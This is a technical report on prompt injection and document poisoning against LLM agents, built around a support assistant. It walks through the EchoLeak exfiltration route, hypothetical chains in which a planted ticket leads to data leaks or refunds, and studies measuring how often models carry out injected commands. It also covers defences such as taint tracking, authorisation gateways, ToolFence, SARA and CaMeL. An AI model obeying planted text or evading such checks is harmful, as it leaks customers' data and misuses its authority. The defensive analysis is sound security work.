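EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a user's emails and files to answer questions. The security company Aim Security published an advisory about it in June 2025. In *The Agentic Kill Chain*, Piccardo, Italiano and Martino class it as a zero-click attack, meaning the victim did not have to open or click anything the attacker sent. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) explains how the attacker's email got into Copilot's input and how the data got out. His account fits the same fields, but the log events in this table are suggestions for where a defender could look.

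| Field | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Copilot's retrieval | None: the model writes its answer | The software that displays the answer, and a Microsoft Teams service that previews links |
| Constraint on arguments | The user's question matches part of the attacker's email | The answer contains an image link with private data in its address, in a format that Copilot's link filter missed | The image address points to the Teams service, which the display software is allowed to contact |
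| Authority needed | To read the user's email, which Copilot had | To answer the user, which Copilot had | To load an image from an approved Microsoft address, which the display software had |
| Data carried forward | The injected text, next to the user's own material | Private data inside the link | None, because the request has reached the attacker |
| Log event | A retrieval that mixes an outside email with internal material | An answer with an unusually long image address | An outgoing request from the Teams service to an unfamiliar site |

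The entry document was a long email that repeated its instructions under headings on many topics, so that many different questions would retrieve it. The attack disclosed data from Copilot's current context.

The model wrote an answer without calling any sink tool, and the data left when other software loaded an image while displaying that answer. An authorisation check on tool calls would have had nothing to refuse, so it would have logged no denial. The firm should add the screen that shows the assistant's answers to its tool inventory, and find out whether that screen loads images or links automatically.

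McHugh distinguishes getting a model to do something it would otherwise refuse from getting an agent to misuse access it already has. He puts EchoLeak mainly in the second group, and chain A belongs there too. He recommends labelling an attack by the tool, sink or effect the attacker targets, because an attacker can phrase the same request in countless ways.

### The Promptware Kill Chain

Security teams often describe conventional intrusions as a kill chain, a series of stages that each serve a purpose for the attacker. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, apply this to promptware, their term for prompts that behave like malware. They list seven stages:

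1. Initial access: the injected text enters the model's input.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model past its safety training or its developer's instructions, which is also known as jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the text has the model find out which files, tools and other agents it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text survives beyond one run, either in a document that the system may retrieve again or in the agent's long-term memory.
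5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what they wanted, such as data or money.

The list may not cover every attack, and the boundaries between stages may not always be sharp. Attackers can skip stages, merge them or carry out several at once, except that command and control depends on persistence.

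Chains A and B have the same stages in this scheme. The ticket gives initial access when the assistant retrieves it, persists because it stays in the corpus, and leads to an action on the objective. Neither chain necessarily includes privilege escalation, because the model reads records and issues refunds every day, and the team accepts that initial access may be enough in such cases. The lookup of another customer's record has no stage of its own, although it is the firm's best chance to notice chain A early. But the stages would prompt an analyst to ask whether the assistant's emails could carry injected text to an assistant at another firm, which a chain ending when the email is sent would not.

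Brodt and colleagues coded 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 by the attack stages involved. None of the 3 from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. None of the 36 had more than five. These counts total 22 attacks with at least four stages, but the paper's abstract gives the number as at least 21 and its introduction as at least 15.

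The trend is plausible, since applications gained memory and more tools over those years, which gave attackers more to work with. But the numbers are weak evidence for it, because the team chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, and had only three for 2023. The stage counts also depend on how the team coded persistence. EchoLeak has four stages partly because the team counts an email that Copilot may retrieve again as persistence. It does not count the poisoned web pages used against Bing Chat in 2023, although a web page can also be read again. Some of the growth may therefore reflect a shift from assistants that browse the web to assistants that search mailboxes.

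Piccardo and colleagues use four phases, in which an agent takes in information, reasons, works with other agents and acts. They tried the framework on an invented fraud involving several agents. Unlike a tool chain, their reasoning phase covers the point at which injected text changes the agent's plan, but a log of tool calls doesn't record that point.

### Tracking text from source to sink

Cai and colleagues begin with a completed log and ask whether text from a source influenced a sink call. They distinguish three ways this can happen:

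- In explicit content propagation, material from the source appears in the sink's arguments, possibly reworded.
- In implicit control influence, none of the material appears there, but the call would have been different or absent if neutral text had replaced the source's output.
- In asynchronous provenance reuse, the agent stores the material and a later session retrieves it.

Their program, NeuroTaint, records where each piece of text came from, including text that passes through the agent's memory. At each sink call, it compares the arguments with the earlier source text. It looks for a marker it planted in the source's output, then for shared strings, then for similar meaning, first across the whole document and then in parts of it. If it finds no match, it asks an LLM whether the agent would have made the same call if the source text had been replaced with something neutral. The LLM's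 answer is a prediction, and Cai and colleagues warn that its confidence score is not a calibrated probability.

They tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios that they built across 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of them, source text reaches or influences the sink. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200. FIDES, an earlier method that relies mainly on labels for sources and sinks, detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

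TaintBench includes 14 scenarios in which the sink's text shares a topic with the source but does not come from it, and NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14. A support assistant's reply about a late parcel nearly always shares a topic with some ticket about a late parcel, so the firm should expect a higher false alarm rate than the benchmark's 8%.

NeuroTaint's detection rate also depends on the model that runs the agent. It detected 93.5% of positive scenarios with GPT-4.1 mini, the model used in the main test, but only 54.7% with Claude Opus 4.6. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached a sink, which the benchmark would still count as missed.

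On chain A, NeuroTaint should detect that the other customer's record moved from `read_customer` to `send_email`. It would also report this kind of flow when the assistant emails a customer about their own order. The definitions have no field for authority, and Cai and colleagues leave the user to confirm whether a flow is harmful. The tracker could help with EchoLeak only if someone had listed displaying an answer as a sink.

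### Forbidden combinations of capabilities

A firm can also look only at what an agent is able to do, ignoring the order of events. Willison's lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and external communication works this way. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) ext
ended the idea to ten forbidden combinations and measured how often they occur among skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an agent. One forbidden combination is the ability to both read files and send data over the network.

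The team collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and used a program to look for signs of eight capabilities in each skill's code and documentation. Of these, 651 skills individually matched none of the forbidden combinations. The team then formed all 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 skills and found that 22.25% of the pairs matched at least one combination, which a scanner that checks one skill at a time would miss.

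Most of the matches were harmless. Two LLMs and then a human reviewer examined 200 of them, 20 for each combination. Weighted by how often each combination occurs, the estimated share of real risks was 18.2% (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). Reading files and using the network are both common abilities, and most pairs that have both have no reason to send the files anywhere.

The study's version of the trifecta covers private data and external communication but leaves out untrusted content, which Wang and colleagues regard as part of how an attack arrives. In document injection, the attacker gets in through untrusted content, so a firm that used their list would have to add a field for who can write the content the agent reads.

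Willison's full trifecta covers chain A, and it covers EchoLeak if the analyst recognises that loading an image is external communication. It does not cover chain B, and none of the ten combinations mentions payments. The firm could write its own rule against combining untrusted text with a tool that moves money. But that rule would flag the assistant permanently and would not identify which of the assistant's refunds to stop.

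Wang and colleagues also tested whether models act on these combinations. They ran 81 trials on three Anthropic models, using direct requests, indirect requests and injected text. Seventeen trials led to a forbidden tool call, but none of the 27 trials with injected text did. In a separate test, they directly asked six models from other companies to download and run a program. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed and in 11 of 18 with a flagged pair installed. In these tests, the request and the choice of model mattered more than the combination of skills. A flagged combination shows the firm what an attack could reach. The firm would need to run trials with planted documents on its own model to learn how often such an attack succeeds.

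## The first half of the chain: from a planted document to a changed plan

Chains A and B both begin with a search that returns the attacker's ticket, and both assume that the ticket's text changes what the model does next. Neither is certain. The firm can judge the risk better by splitting this first half of a chain into three conditions:

1. Write: the attacker can put a document in the corpus.
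2. Retrieve: a search that the agent runs returns that document.
3. Act: the model proposes a different call because of the document's text.

All three have to hold, so the chance of a changed plan is a product:

P(changed plan) = P(write) × P(retrieve, given write) × P(act, given retrieve)

For the support assistant, the first factor is 1, because anyone can open a ticket. Other agents are exposed in less obvious ways. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) points out that software often copies a user's input into the error message it logs. Anyone who can trigger an error can therefore write to a log that a debugging agent will read later.

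Experiments usually measure only one of the other two factors. Multiplying a retrieval rate from one study by an action rate from another would be a mistake, because text that ranks highly in a search may work badly as an instruction.

### How a few documents can rank highly

The list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning is its embedding. A search usually compares the embedding of the query, e_q, with that of each document, e_d, by the cosine of the angle between them:

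sim(q, d) = (e_q · e_d) / (‖e_q‖ ‖e_d‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The search returns the k passages with the highest scores, with k often between 3 and 20. A planted document only has to score higher than the k-th best passage for one query, so the size of the corpus matters less than the number of passages on the same topic. If the firm's corpus has 200,000 passages and 30 of them concern late parcels, a planted ticket about a late parcel competes mainly with those 30.

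An attacker who wants to appear in searches on many different subjects has a harder job. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, measured how often this works. They planted 10 or 50 documents in collections of millions and counted the share of test queries for which at least one planted document reached the top 20. They gave the attacker full access to the retriever, including its weights, but tested on queries that the attacker had not used in preparing the documents. With 50 planted documents, five of the eight retrievers gave these results on three standard sets of questions:

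| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Contriever and BGE-M3 are older designs, while the other three build on LLMs. Contriever does badly partly because it ranks documents by dot product without dividing by the embeddings' magnitudes, so a document can score well just because its embedding has a large magnitude. Li and colleagues could not explain why GTE did so well, because its developers have not published how they trained it.

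The team also tried documents prepared for one retriever on each of the others, and the success rate was below 1% for every pair. They warn that an attacker who first trained a good imitation of the target retriever might do much better.

These low figures are weak evidence about tickets, because the planted documents were 50-token strings that had to match a wide range of unseen questions. A customer's ordinary paragraph about a late parcel can be retrieved when a staff member asks about late parcels, even if the customer has no access to the retriever.

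### Corrupted answers and induced actions

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on systems that retrieve documents, distinguishes planted text that serves as misleading evidence from planted text that carries instructions. A retrieved ticket claiming that the firm pays double for late parcels could corrupt the assistant's answer to a policy question, while one telling the assistant to issue a refund is meant to cause a tool call.

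Researchers have studied corrupted answers for longer. PoisonedRAG, an attack from 2024, planted passages to make a model give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) puts its success rate at 90% on standard question sets.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, examined what such a rate leaves out. They tested PoisonedRAG's passages on 100 questions from each of two sets, with Llama 3 8B, a small model, reading the top five search results. They saved four answers to each question, covering every combination of with or without planted passages and with or without a defence. On HotpotQA with no defence, the attacker's chosen answer appeared somewhere in 17 of 100 responses when nothing was planted, 60 with one planted passage per question, and 96 with five.

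Searching for the attacker's answer as a text string also counts responses that mention it but reject it. When Dahal and Xiong had another LLM judge whether each response gave the attacker's answer as true, the 60 fell to 35.

The researchers' assessment of TrustRAG also depended on the measure. This defence filters suspicious passages, then tries to resolve conflicts between the retrieved text and what the model already knows. By string matching, it prevented 20 successful attacks that used one planted passage but introduced 20 others, leaving the total at 60. Counting only the prevented attacks would have suggested that it stopped a third of them. By the LLM judge's count, however, it reduced successful attacks from 35 to 11. When the researchers read the 40 cases that had changed under string matching, they confirmed 16 of the prevented attacks and only 6 of the introduced ones.

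TrustRAG therefore helped, but the experiment doesn't establish how much it reduced answer quality. On 200 HotpotQA questions with no planted passages, the judge could not determine whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers were correct. TrustRAG may have lowered the attack rate partly by producing vague answers.

One planted passage was nearly always enough. Dahal and Xiong reran the model with each planted passage on its own, and at least one passage reproduced the result in 57 of the 60 cases and in all of the 96. A firm can't assume that an attacker must get several tickets into the same search.

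### Planted text and agents' actions

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested an agent's actions by running OpenClaw on a real server with test email and chat accounts, a browser and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They ran each of five models through 169 cases in which an attacker used text to try to make the agent do something harmful, such as forward a summary of private emails or transfer money. An LLM judged the results using evidence such as sent emails and transaction records, and counted an attack as successful only if the text affected the run and the attacker achieved their goal.

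| Where the attacker's text was | Cases per model | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% (all five models) | 100% (all five models) |
| Email | 50 | 2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 20% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Files on the server | 50 | 0% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 50% (GLM-5) |
| Public web post | 50 | 0% (four models) | 20% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% (the other four) |
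| All | 169 | 10.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 29.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The email, file and web cases are the closest to a planted ticket, because the model receives the text as a tool result. Across those 150 cases, the success rate ranged from 0.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 20.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The overall rates are higher mainly because of the group chats.

Zhao and colleagues ran each case once per model and gave no confidence intervals, so small differences between models mean little. The rates also leave out runs in which the text changed the agent's plan but the attack then failed. For the support assistant, such a run could produce a denial.

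Shah tested eight models as agents that read cloud logs and error reports and run commands to fix problems. Each model read 32 texts with an injected command and, for comparison, 10 harmless texts without one, five times each. The test software intercepted every command, so the rates count what the models proposed. The last column comes from trials in which the system prompt told the model to report its findings and not carry out any fixes.

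| Model | Proposed the injected command word for word | Proposed any dangerous command | Proposed a dangerous command when nothing was injected | Proposed the injected command despite the instruction not to fix anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
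| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 proposed dangerous commands about as often with harmless text as with injected text, so its 15.6% is not evidence that an attack influenced it, although its 8.8% is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never proposed an injected command, but it proposed other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the trials with injected text and in none of the trials with harmless text. This suggests that an attacker's document can change a plan without producing the call the attacker wanted, though the comparison is rough because there were only ten harmless texts.

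Models sometimes made dangerous proposals even when they recognised an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the injection in 71.9% of trials. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from an injected command and proposed the rest of it, which would have changed a setting in a production system.

Both studies date from spring 2026, and Shah included models that were already old, so the spread between models is a better guide than any single rate. A firm that changes its model should repeat the test with its own tools and documents.

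### Controls on writing and searching

Restricting who may write to the corpus affects the write condition. For the support assistant, the firm would have to restrict who can write delivery notes as well as tickets. That still wouldn't protect against a staff member, or someone with a staff member's password, who edits the wiki.

Limiting retrieval to documents that the user has permission to open directly affects the retrieve condition, but it mainly protects confidential material. It would not stop a planted ticket, because support staff are allowed to read every ticket.

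A limit based on the task would do more. Suppose `search_docs` returned only wiki pages and tickets from the customer whose ticket the staff member is answering. Chain B would fail unless the staff member was answering one of the attacker's tickets. Chain A would still work, because it starts when a staff member asks for help with the attacker's own ticket. But the assistant could no longer look up how colleagues solved similar problems for other customers. Zhao et al. and Shah both had their agents read the attacker's text in every case, so their results can't show how much such a limit would help.

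The search method also affects the retrieve condition. Thornton combined embedding search with a keyword score:

score(q, d) = α × v(q, d) + (1 − α) × b(q, d)

Here v is the embedding score and b is the keyword score, each rescaled from 0 to 1 for the query, and α sets the balance between them. The attacks used pairs of documents, and both documents in a pair had to reach the top five. In a collection of 67,941 questions and answers about computer security, 19 of 50 pairs did so with embedding search alone, and none did with the combined score.

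Thornton recommends the combination as a first line of defence, but other results in the same paper weaken the case for it. Attackers who prepared their documents for both scores succeeded in 20% to 44% of trials, depending on α, although these trials used a smaller collection. In a sample of Wikipedia articles, all 25 pairs reached the top five with either method. Thornton counts those attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for harmless queries and so would be easy to notice. In chain B, however, appearing for more queries helps the attacker, because every extra search that returns the ticket is another chance of a refund. An ordinary ticket about a late parcel also already shares both words and meaning with a question about late parcels.

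### Labels, warnings and detectors

A source label tells the model where a passage came from, so it affects the act condition. The group chat results in LivePI suggest this effect. Every group chat attack succeeded, even when the sender had no permission to message the agent privately. Zhao and colleagues traced how the software handled these messages and found that it passed them to the model under the same label as the user's own requests, while tool results had a separate label.

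The mislabelling probably contributed, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, because the group chat attacks were direct requests while those in emails and files used various disguises. Measuring that effect would require delivering the same text under both labels. Meanwhile, a firm can check that its own software never gives a customer's words the label meant for staff.

Warnings in the prompt also affect the act condition, with mixed results. When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the share of HotpotQA answers that gave the attacker's claim as true rose from 35% to 61% with one planted passage. Shah's instruction not to carry out fixes worked much better on most models, but it also forbids the job that many debugging agents are built to do. The firm could use a similar instruction for staff who only want information, and offer refunds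 through a separate mode.

Content detectors check search results for suspicious text before the model reads them. Removing a planted passage has the same effect as the search not returning it. Shah tested three detectors on the 32 texts with injected commands. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and an open-source classifier from ProtectAI each flagged one, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail did not inspect tool results. According to Shah, the detectors flagged the same commands when he removed the surrounding log format. A ticket disguises a planted request in a similar way, because customers routinely ask for refunds in tickets.

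Other detectors use the search scores instead of the wording. Dahal and Xiong tested three, each set to raise a false alarm on about 1% of ordinary searches. They concentrated on two, one that measures the gap between scores and one that measures their spread. Each of the two caught 59 of the 60 responses containing the attacker's answer when there was one planted passage per HotpotQA question, but none of the 96 when there were five. This is probably because one planted passage's score stands out from the other four, while five planted passages have similar scores. An attacker who plants passages by opening tickets could defeat such a detector by opening more of them.

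Zhao and colleagues reduced the success rate of LivePI's attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex to 0% by combining a text filter with an authorisation check on tool calls. They did not report results for each defence separately, and they wrote the rules with LivePI's attacks in mind, so the result doesn't show what the filter achieved.

### Withdrawn documents

The wiki may still contain last year's refund policy because a colleague marked it as out of date instead of deleting it. Removing such documents from search results affects the retrieve condition. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested what happens when these documents stay in the results. The withdrawn documents came from the defender, so no attacker had to meet the write condition.

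The team stored a withdrawn policy and its replacement in five memory systems for agents. In each scenario, the withdrawn policy permitted something harmful that its replacement forbade. Two of the systems returned the withdrawn policy even though they had marked it as invalid. One of them did so only after the team changed a setting. Both ranked it above its replacement in every scenario. Neither passed the mark on to the model, which received two contradictory policies with no indication of which was current.

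Across nine models and 1,620 trials on those two systems, the models chose the harmful action 43.1% of the time. Telling the models to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%. When the search excluded records marked as invalid, the rate was zero.

In a further experiment on one of the systems, the agents had decoy tools, which recorded each call but did nothing. The tools appeared to read files, run system commands, send data out and use an approved service. Nine models each made ten attempts at four tasks, which gives 360 runs for each defence:

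| Defence | Runs in which the model called a dangerous tool | Runs in which a secret got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 9 |
| Search excludes withdrawn records | 8 | 0 |
| Guardrail refuses dangerous system commands | 62 | 7 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that a defence has to act before the model reads the text. Their experiment supports this for the guardrail they tested, but not for authorisation checks in general. The guardrail covered only commands it classified as dangerous, and it refused a command in 9 of the 360 runs. Nothing stopped a model from sending the secret out through another tool. A check that applied the current policy to every tool might have done much better.

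Some of this carries over to planted documents. Eight of the nine scenarios in the main experiment used statements of policy, not commands, and these still changed what the models chose to do. A false policy in a ticket could lead to a refund without instructing the assistant to issue one. The ninth scenario is closer to document injection because its withdrawn record was an order to grant someone access. The models obeyed it in 63.9% of trials, and excluding withdrawn records again reduced this to zero.

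The search filter's success does not carry over to planted documents, because it relied on somebody having already marked the harmful records. A newly planted ticket looks as current as any other. Checking who wrote each document could exclude a stranger's ticket, but it would let through the firm's own outdated policy.

The filter becomes useful once the firm has found a planted ticket and wants to withdraw it. Someone should then repeat a search that used to return the ticket and confirm that the ticket no longer appears. Tran and colleagues cite a case in which Microsoft 365 Copilot revealed content from a confidential document that its owner had supposedly deleted.

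The firm also has to look for text that the assistant wrote under the ticket's influence. Shen and colleagues saved agents' harmful decisions to the shared memory as new records and then gave other agents related tasks. Even with the filter on, those agents chose the harmful action in 71.6% of runs at the first step and 83.1% at the third, because nobody had marked the saved decisions as invalid. When the memory system selected which records to keep, it discarded most of these, and the rate at the first step was 7.5%. The support assistant keeps no memory, but the same thing could happen if staff paste its answers into the wiki.

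## How an authorisation check decides on a tool call

Once a ticket has changed the model's plan, the authorisation check can still stop the resulting call. To decide, the check may need to know:

- who is asking
- which task they gave the assistant
- which tool the model wants to call, and with which arguments
- where the data in those arguments came from

It then allows the call, refuses it, or holds it until a person approves.

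Surapani and colleagues divide this information into two graphs. The first shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom. In the support assistant's case, the staff member passes authority to the assistant, within limits set by the firm. The second shows where content came from and where it can go. A check using only the first graph could establish that the assistant is allowed to issue refunds. Using only the second, it could establish that the amount was copied from a ticket, but not whether a staff member had asked for that refund.

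### Complete mediation and least privilege

Two of the computer security principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975 apply directly to tool calls. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Least privilege means that each program and user has only the privileges their job requires.

Under complete mediation, the firm checks every call the assistant proposes, including the tenth refund in a session, rather than approving the assistant once at login. Under least privilege, an assistant answering one customer's ticket should not be able to open every customer's record.

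Complete mediation fails if the agent can avoid the check. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls from a separate machine. The paper tested it with two agent programs that still had their own tools for running commands, opening files and reading web pages. The model used those tools and never contacted the gateway. The paper suggests scanning the agent's configuration for duplicate tools, or putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Its strongest remedy is to keep passwords and keys on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it has no credentials to use.

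The check has to run outside the model because the model reads the attacker's text alongside any rule in the system prompt and may follow the attacker's text instead. Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AIRGuard*, using GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, a set of 150 simulated work tasks. Attacks succeeded in 22% of malicious tasks with no defence, 17% with the policy in the prompt, and 4% when separate software enforced it. Enforcement also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 86% to 75%, while the prompt alone left it unchanged.

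Kodathala argues that the check should also run on a different machine from the agent, because an attacker who controls the agent's process controls any check inside it. He did not compare his gateway with a check inside the agent's process, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

### Tool lists and identity

The simplest rule lists the tools that each kind of user may call and denies all other calls. The check needs only the user's identity and the name of the tool the model requested.

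In aiAuthZ, each user message carries a timestamp, a single-use number and a signature made with the user's secret key. The gateway treats the sender of the latest verified message as the person making the request, and every tool call must include that message's identifier. A ticket that claims to come from a manager gives the call no extra authority, because it isn't signed with the manager's key.

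Kodathala ran eight attack scenarios five times each on 15 models. The 14 models that completed the full set declined between 38% and 100% of the scenarios, where a scenario counted as declined only if the model never proposed the dangerous call. The gateway refused every dangerous call. Kodathala acknowledges that this follows directly from the policy, which prohibited those tools for that user.

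His comparison on nine cases from a study of agent failures is more informative. The full policy stopped all nine attacks, while a version that checked arguments but not identity stopped four. In the other five, the attacker posed as the agent's owner and used a tool the owner needed, so the reduced version could not block the attacker without also blocking the owner.

Checking identity gives less protection against document injection, because the attacker's ticket takes effect during a real staff member's session. The signature is valid, and the staff member is entitled to use all four tools.

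### Limits on arguments

The firm's £50 refund limit and its rule on email recipients both restrict arguments. aiAuthZ can limit file paths, web addresses, recipients and the amount of data written. It can also cap the number of calls to each tool in a given period.

Kodathala tested a gateway that allowed payments only to known accounts, using the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that places injected instructions in the tool results of simulated agents. The gateway blocked all seven calls that two models made on the attacker's behalf, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Because the test was small, blocking that one payment reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models. No attack succeeded in the runs without a defence either, so on these tasks the limit reduced task completion without lowering the attack success rate.

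### Authority derived from the task

A fixed limit is the same whatever the staff member asked for. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) instead derives permissions from each request. Before the agent starts work, an LLM reads the request and operator-reviewed tool descriptions, then lists the calls the task needs. It receives no retrieved documents, so a planted ticket cannot influence this list.

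Each permission names a tool, the kind of effect it may have and, for calls that change something, how many times the agent may use it. It also gives a rule for each argument:

- A pinned argument must equal a value in the request or in a trusted record.
- A derived argument must appear in the output of a named tool during the current session.
- A free argument can take any value.

Suppose a staff member writes, "Refund customer 2107 £30 and let them know." The permission for `issue_refund` would fix the customer and the amount and allow one use. The permission for `send_email` could take the recipient from the customer's record and leave the wording unrestricted.

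Ordinary code, not a model, compares each proposed call with these permissions. If a call breaks a rule, the code refuses it. If no permission covers the call, a separate LLM reviews it and may add a permission. If it does, the agent has to propose the call again.

On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%. It did much worse on AgentLAB, where the attacker spreads text over several records so that a harmful action looks like a necessary step. There, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 76.3% without a defence to 29.4%. Li and colleagues say that the reviewing model can be led to approve overly broad permissions.

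The argument rules provide much of the protection. When the team removed them in a test with Llama 3.3 70B, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. In another experiment, permissions that checked only the tool's name refused 31 of 285 unauthorised calls, while the full set of rules refused 280. The figure of 280 overstates the protection, because the team had added calls that broke its rules on the order of steps and the number of uses.

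*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) presents SARA, which also derives a task's limits from the request but focuses more on how an action first arose. An LLM reads each tool result without seeing the user's goal and decides whether the text urges an action. If it does, SARA records the suggested tool and arguments. For example, SARA records an email address as a suggested recipient if it appears in "forward the report to this address", but not if it is only listed as contact information.

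The record does not block anything by itself. From then on, however, SARA reviews every call with an outside effect, asking three things:

1. Does the call fit the user's goal?
2. Do the earlier steps it depends on belong to the task?
3. Does each argument have support from the request, from an earlier authorised call or from a safe default?

A suggested value does not gain support just because it appears again in a later tool result. Otherwise, an attacker's address could look legitimate after the agent had handled it a few times.

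With GPT-4o mini, SARA cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 15.79% to 0.06%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 72.46% to 66.67%. When the developers stopped tracking suggested actions, the attack success rate rose to 3.37%. When they stopped using earlier authorised calls as support, no attacks succeeded, but task completion under attack fell by about ten percentage points. Many legitimate arguments, such as file identifiers, become known only while the agent is working.

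SARA begins its full review only after it finds text that urges an action. A ticket that merely states a false refund policy might not trigger that review, so a refund based on the policy could go through. SARA's developers say it is not meant to stop attacks that rely on false data alone.

### Rules on where data may go

A data-flow rule depends on where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. Suppose the firm attaches a set of permitted readers to every document and record. The check would allow an email with body m to recipient r only if

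r ∈ readers(d₁) ∩ readers(d₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(dₙ)

where d₁ to dₙ are the items that m draws on. Staff and customer 2107 may read customer 2107's record, while staff and customer 3350 may read customer 3350's ticket. If an email draws on both, only staff are in both sets, so the check refuses to send it to either customer.

The hard part is knowing what the email draws on, because in the usual agent loop anything in the model's input might have influenced its output. If the check treated every email as drawing on everything the model had read, one search that returned another customer's ticket would block any reply to the customer who needed help. Internal wiki pages would also block replies until someone marked them as suitable for customers.

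CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses one LLM to plan the task from the user's request alone and write the plan as a program. A second LLM processes untrusted text. A special interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and applies the firm's rules at each tool call. Because the plan comes from the trusted request, text in a ticket cannot add a refund to it. This design makes the agent less flexible, since many legitimate tasks require it to decide its next step after reading something.

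FIDES, also from 2025, labels data as well, with one label for how far the agent can trust it and another for who may see it. Its rules depend on accurate labels, and it missed nearly half of the flows in the TaintBench test described earlier. That test used completed logs, so it doesn't show how many attacks FIDES would stop during a session.

Later tests of CaMeL found that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks, but their results differ on its overhead and on how much it reduces task completion. Li and colleagues compared it with ToolFence on Qwen3-max. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 43.1%. CaMeL also took almost 13 times as long as an undefended agent, while ToolFence took 1.63 times as long. In *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, CaMeL processed only about twice as much input text as an undefended agent. Task completion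 fell by 32 percentage points with GPT-4o mini but by 16 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which suggests that the loss depends heavily on the model writing the programs. Developers of competing systems ran both sets of tests.

### Decisions on chains A and B

In chain A, the staff member asked for help answering the attacker's ticket. In chain B, suppose they asked only what the firm offers customers whose parcels arrive late. The table shows the decision under each kind of rule on its own, and also includes a £48 refund that nobody requested.

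| Rule | Chain B: refund of £480 | Unrequested refund of £48 | Chain A: email containing another customer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list and identity | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| £50 limit and recipient rule | Deny | Allow | Allow |
| Authority derived from the task | Deny | Deny | Allow, if the earlier lookup succeeded |
| Permitted readers | Allow, because no private data leaves | Allow, for the same reason | Deny |

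The £50 limit blocks the £480 refund but not the £48 one. A task-based rule should block both, because answering a question about policy does not require a refund. That protection weakens if the staff member writes "deal with this ticket", which could reasonably include paying the customer something.

Because the attacker opened the ticket in chain A, the firm's written rules allow all three calls, and the log shows no denial.

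A task-based rule in ToolFence might stop the lookup by requiring the customer number to come from the search results, but the attacker wrote the other customer's number into the ticket, so it appears in those results too. The rule limits the task to the ticket opener's data only if the search service returns that person's customer number in a separate field and the permission points to that field. SARA might also refuse the lookup if it detected that the ticket contained a request for it.

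Once the record is in the model's input, only a rule about whose data may go to whom can stop the email, because the recipient is correct and the wording is unrestricted. ToolFence's five remaining errors in the test of 285 calls had a similar cause. All five came from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's, so the account passed every check on its source.

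### AIRGuard's runtime control

AIRGuard combines several of these rules and adds a risk assessment. It converts each call into a common format that records the capability, the target, the expected effect and the source that most influenced the call. It then checks whether the call is authorised. Only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise a call, and the authorisation covers particular targets for a limited time.

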